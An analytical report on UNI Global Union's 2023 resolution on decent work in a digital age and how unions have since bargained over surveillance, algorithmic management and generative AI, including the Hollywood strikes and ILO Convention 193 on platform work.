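In its strategic plan, UNI Global Union partly addresses the problem of individual consent by treating the collection and use of workers' data as a subject for collective bargaining. A union could therefore object to a monitoring system even if every employee had signed a consent form.

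The health and safety motion opposes the steady rise in work intensity, while the digital motion allows higher targets if employers negotiate them. A union that accepted 75 calls a shift in exchange for better pay could cite the digital motion in its defence, and its critics could cite the health and safety motion. The trade clause is unusually strong because governments would need the unions' agreement on how trade deals treat the design and use of new technologies. The social media clause covers the "red tagging" of trade unionists, which means publicly branding them as communists or terrorists.

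### The union cases presented in Philadelphia

UNI Global Union's *Day 2 Programme* scheduled 80 minutes for the digital session on the afternoon of 29 August and listed six panellists, some from technology companies and others from unions dealing with technology elsewhere. Stefanie Nutzenberger, a board member of ver.di, presented an agreement with the fashion retailer H&M that gives shop workers a greater say in how the company uses new technology. UNI called the agreement the first of its kind, but its report of the session does not include the terms, so it is difficult to tell how much say the workers have.

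The day before, Nutzenberger had spoken about Amazon, a very different employer. UNI Global Union's *Organizing, Gender equality and Amazon workers rising* (2023) reports that ver.di was still fighting there for collective agreements and against excessive surveillance. She credited striking German workers with starting that fight. At a company like this, a union has to win the right to bargain before it can use most of the digital resolution.

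Riccardo Saccone, national secretary of the Italian communications union SLC CGIL, reported that his union had ensured that career progress, shift allocation and the daily organisation of work did not depend solely on an algorithm's evaluations. The resolution's rule on discipline would probably not cover these decisions. But "solely" is a weak safeguard, because a manager who usually follows the score can still claim to have considered other things.

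Sonia Kgomo, a content moderator for Facebook in Kenya who was organising with the union COWU, sent a video message. UNI Global Union reports that she described depression, anxiety and suicide attempts among people who filter disturbing material from social media. The digital motion does not specifically address content moderation. The health and safety motion is more useful to moderators because it claims a right for all workers to know the dangers of their jobs and to refuse unsafe work. But viewing disturbing material is a moderator's job, so a union would probably also need to negotiate limits on daily exposure and access to counselling.

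Other speakers concentrated on organising workers at the companies that build the technology. Kwak Chang-Young of the Microsoft union in South Korea said its campaign had helped start others at Google, Amazon Web Services and Meta. Alan McAvinney of the Alphabet Workers Union argued that employees of companies with global strategies need a global strategy too. Lowell Peterson spoke for the Writers Guild of America East, whose members were on strike partly over AI. Delegates left the session for a rally with the striking writers and actors. The motion before the Congress did not mention generative AI by name.

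## Generative AI and the use made of the 2023 mandate

In July 2023, a few weeks before the Philadelphia Congress, UNI gave delegates a background report with a section on generative AI. The Board's digital motion refers only to "artificial intelligence". The adopted text is not public, and an amendment may have added "generative AI". The timetable may explain why the Board left the term out. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and affiliates received the draft motions for the women's conference two months later. If the Board kept to a similar schedule for the main Congress, it chose its topics before most employers had tried a chatbot.

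The wording of point (g) could matter in a dispute. It covers data collection and surveillance "along with the resulting artificial intelligence", which fits software that runs on data about workers. A bank that uses a chatbot to draft letters to customers may collect no data on its clerks, so it could argue that the rules on transparency and proportionality do not apply. The points on job losses and shared gains refer to technology in general, so a union could easily use them.

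### UNI's position in 2023

In the background report, UNI Global Union described chatbots as still too unreliable for most purposes, though many people expected the errors to decrease. Employers were experimenting anyway, and consultants were selling advice on writing prompts. IBM and the British telecoms company BT predicted they would need fewer assistants, but very few companies had made such cuts yet.

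Unlike algorithmic management, a chatbot can save time, so unions and employers have to negotiate not only the pace of work but also whether the saved hours lead to redundancies, profit, higher pay or a shorter week.

To show how many jobs might change, UNI cited a study by OpenAI and Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania, which found that language models could have "some effect" on 80 per cent of the US workforce. The figure measures exposure and does not predict job losses. The researchers counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering its quality. The 80 per cent had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and only about 19 per cent had half or more. A nurse who spends a tenth of her shift writing notes could be among the 80 per cent, even though a language model cannot do the physical work of caring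 for patients. UNI also cited the finding that higher-paid jobs would be the most affected, unlike in earlier waves of automation.

UNI mentioned that some important figures in the field consider the technology an existential threat to humanity. It also noted that many people wanted a global regulator and wanted any AI tool to be approved or certified before release. It neither endorsed nor rejected these views. UNI had gone further in its ten AI principles, which called for global governance bodies and a convention.

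UNI's advice to affiliates was firmer. It said every union should put generative AI on the agenda for bargaining or social dialogue, to be prepared. UNI thought many of its recommendations on algorithmic management also applied to chatbots, so unions could start with early notice, training and explanations in plain language.

### The Hollywood strikes as a model

UNI's example was the American film and television industry, where writers and actors were on strike. The actors wanted control over their images and voices. People's World reports fears that studios would record a performer once and reuse a digital copy indefinitely without further pay, and would treat writers' dialogue similarly. Other creative workers had sued OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission. UNI expected the strikes to set an important precedent for negotiating limits on the technology.

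Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, executive director of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, hosted the opening night in Philadelphia while 160,000 actors were on strike, according to UNI Global Union. Liz Shuler, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, asked what would happen to everyone else if AI could threaten creative workers. She wanted unions involved from the beginning, when employers decide whether and how to use AI. The AFL-CIO was looking to UNI and European unions for methods.

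UNI chose its model before anyone knew whether the strikes would succeed. The writers ended their 148-day strike about a month after the Congress. UNI Global Union's *Unions gather to share, learn and strategize on AI’s “perils and promises”* (2024) summarises their contract as preventing AI from replacing writers' work and requiring fair pay on projects that use it. Under the contract, studios may still generate text with AI, but the output does not count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce the credit or pay of the person who rewrites it. Studios must also tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and cannot require them to use AI software. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on old scripts.

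Few affiliates could easily copy this. The Writers Guild negotiates with the major studios as a group, and its members can halt much of the industry's production by striking. Most service unions have far less leverage. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* describes a 2024 study of 148 UNI Europa affiliates in 32 countries, in which only 20 per cent had collective agreements on the subject. Bargaining is well established in much of Europe, so the share is probably lower elsewhere.

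### From the 2024 sector conference to Nyon

In April 2024, delegates representing workers in 95 countries approved a plan for 2024 to 2028 at the world conference of ICTS, UNI's sector for telecoms, tech, video games and business services. The last of the plan's five parts has nearly the same title as the Philadelphia session on technology. According to UNI Global Union's *Building worker power, demanding decent work in the digital age* (2024), that part aims to limit the harm from AI and new ways of organising work, and to help workers learn new skills. The sector would promote collective bargaining, maintain a database on remote work and seek commitments on skills in global agreements.

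Delegates also took up matters that the digital motion left out. The plan calls for industry standards on content moderation. Kenya's COWU was already working, with Ford Foundation support, on international health and safety standards for moderators. An emergency motion demanded an end to excessive layoffs in tech and gaming, though UNI's account does not attribute the layoffs to AI.

On 11 November 2024, more than 100 union leaders met for a day at UNI's headquarters in Nyon to discuss AI. UNI's report of the meeting refers readers to the "Resolution on Decent Work in a Digital Age". This is the most direct public sign that UNI's staff connected their work on generative AI to the Philadelphia decision.

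The main speaker was Daron Acemoglu, an economist who had won a Nobel prize that year. He told the unions that "just saying no to technology is not a viable strategy", but that they would lose in the long run if they bargained only over wages and conditions. In his view, automation gives businesses a powerful weapon, whereas technology that makes workers more productive would let companies pay more and employ more people. He therefore argued that unions should bargain over which technology a company introduces, and that they need their own experts so that employers and consultants are not the only people in negotiations who understand it.

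Whether companies would employ more people depends on demand. If a tool helps call-centre agents handle 25 per cent more calls and customers do not call more often, the company needs a fifth fewer agents. A union that accepted Acemoglu's argument would still have reason to negotiate job protection.

Some affiliates had already won terms of this kind. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a large American affiliate, presented its approach in Nyon. CWA reports that its contract at the Associated Press news agency allows generative AI "only with the direct involvement and oversight of employees". The agency also may not use AI to dismiss an employee, eliminate a position or cut benefits. This comes close to the resolution's demand that nobody should lose a job to technology, although the agency could presumably still cut a post and attribute the cut to falling revenue.

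Deutsche Telekom's works council developed guidelines that prohibit using AI to analyse employees' mental or emotional states. The 2023 motion would probably allow a call centre to score an agent's tone of voice if she consented, so the guidelines are stricter. UNI spread these examples, in line with point (g), but the affiliates and works councils that negotiated the terms deserve the credit for them.

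Collective bargaining cannot help workers in places without unions, and Sofia Scasserra, an Argentine researcher who also works with the commercial workers' union FAECYS, told the meeting that many of the changes were happening in such places. She wanted the international movement to set an agenda for each sector and region and lobby governments for it.

### Hoffman's demands in 2025 and 2026

Christy Hoffman spoke for UNI at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025) presents her message as a choice between letting AI widen the gap between rich and poor and giving workers a say. She said that even modest projections had AI displacing many millions of people within five years. According to UNI Europa, she shared the panel with the heads of the ILO, Airbus and the recruitment company Adecco. She called for policies centred on people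 and for rules set through bargaining, but her published remarks do not propose a specific law.

More than 70 employers signed a Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work at the summit. UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025) lists commitments to bargaining, union consultation, training and better labour standards in the AI supply chain. Hoffman welcomed the pledge. The pledge resembles several of UNI's demands, but UNI's support does not show that UNI helped draft it. A union could quote the pledge in negotiations, though it probably could not take a signatory to arbitration over it.

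Hoffman was more specific in an interview at the Thomson Reuters Foundation's Trust Conference, published by Eco-Business as *Give workers a say in AI rollout, says union head*. She wanted workers to have notice of new systems and a say in how employers use them and who gets training. She also wanted every alternative considered before a worker loses a job, and a shorter working week to be up for discussion. She said workers had little confidence in the "retraining obsession", so training had to lead to actual jobs. Companies, she added, were putting pressure on the remaining staff by hiring fewer coders and telling existing employees to supervise AI instead.

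Most of these demands follow the 2023 digital motion, but Hoffman also wanted companies that develop or deploy AI to pay taxes in proportion to the effects of their products. The digital motion contains nothing on tax, though UNI Global Union called for excess profit taxes and international cooperation on taxing digital business in another motion that year. Hoffman returned to the subject in January 2026, complaining that there was "almost no serious discussion about who pays the costs of disruption" (Business Report, 2026). She asked governments for new tax structures and public investment, and asked employers to stop resisting unions.

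UNI also pursued the subject through the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for postal services, with which it signed a four-year cooperation agreement in December 2025. The UPU's *UNI and UPU renew and strengthen cooperation agreement* lists digitalization and the rapid introduction of new technologies among the pressures on the sector. The UPU is an intergovernmental body, so postal workers would still need agreements with their own employers.

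### The ILO's platform-work convention

The International Labour Conference adopted its platform-work standard, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) lists pay, safety, social security, algorithmic management and correct worker classification among the convention's subjects. The convention covers online freelancers and data workers as well as drivers and couriers, according to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*.

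| Subject | UNI's 2023 digital resolution | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | All workers | Platform workers |
| Information | Access to personal data and algorithmic assessments | Notice of automated systems that affect their work |
| Automated decisions | A human in command whenever surveillance or algorithmic management leads to discipline | Explanation and human review of significant decisions |
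| Legal force | None for employers or states | Binding on countries that ratify it |

Suppose an app suspends a courier on a Friday night because its software flags possible fraud. Under the convention, she can ask for an explanation and have a person review the suspension, but she may lose the weekend's income while she waits. Under the resolution, a person would have to be in command when the company imposes the penalty, assuming a suspension counts as discipline. The convention would give her enforceable rights once her country had ratified it and written it into national law, but it would not directly benefit an employee in an ordinary call centre.

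Neither Human Rights Watch nor Digital Watch mentions UNI in its account of the treaty. Unions as a group took part, because workers' delegates vote at the conference alongside governments and employers, but this does not show that UNI influenced the text. The similarities are also weak evidence of UNI's influence, since European data protection law already gave people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

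### Whether to bargain or resist

Some unions think negotiating over AI concedes too much. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes US union leaders who embrace the technology and face opposition from their own members. National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support a bill to pause the construction of data centres until federal safeguards are in place. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill in March 2026. Sanders had earlier told delegates in Philadelphia that technology offered unlimited possibilities if workers shared the benefits.

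Critics of AI expect further job losses, and opponents of data centres object to their water use, noise, air pollution and effect on electricity bills. Other unionists see AI as inevitable and think that regulation can make it tolerable, or that AI may even create jobs. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that the building trades are already benefiting from the boom in data centres.

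UNI favours bargaining. Hoffman argues that German companies have introduced technology more successfully when workers supported it. Sylvia Ramos, who spoke for the CWA in Nyon, thinks unions can act faster than governments. Both arguments assume that the employer has to negotiate. A union without recognition may get further with a political campaign, especially if it has allies among local residents. But a pause in data centre construction would not stop an insurance company from replacing clerks with a model that runs in an existing one.

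The two approaches also overlap. The Association of Flight Attendants is part of the CWA, and the Hollywood writers refused to work for nearly five months to get a negotiated clause. In its 2023 texts, UNI calls for data centres to run on green energy but does not call for a moratorium.

### The next Congress

The next Congress is due in 2027, probably in Australia. UNI's president, Gerard Dwyer, comes from the Australian union SDA, which is consistent with that location but does not confirm it. By early December 2026, UNI did not appear to have announced a date or city, or published any draft motions on AI.

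Drafting may nevertheless have begun. If the Congress met in August 2027 and followed UNI Europa's deadlines, motions would be due in February and amendments in May. If it instead followed the calendar of the 2023 women's conference, topics would first have been discussed in May 2026, and amendments would close in March 2027. An affiliate that wants the next resolution to name generative AI would probably have to propose the wording in early 2027.
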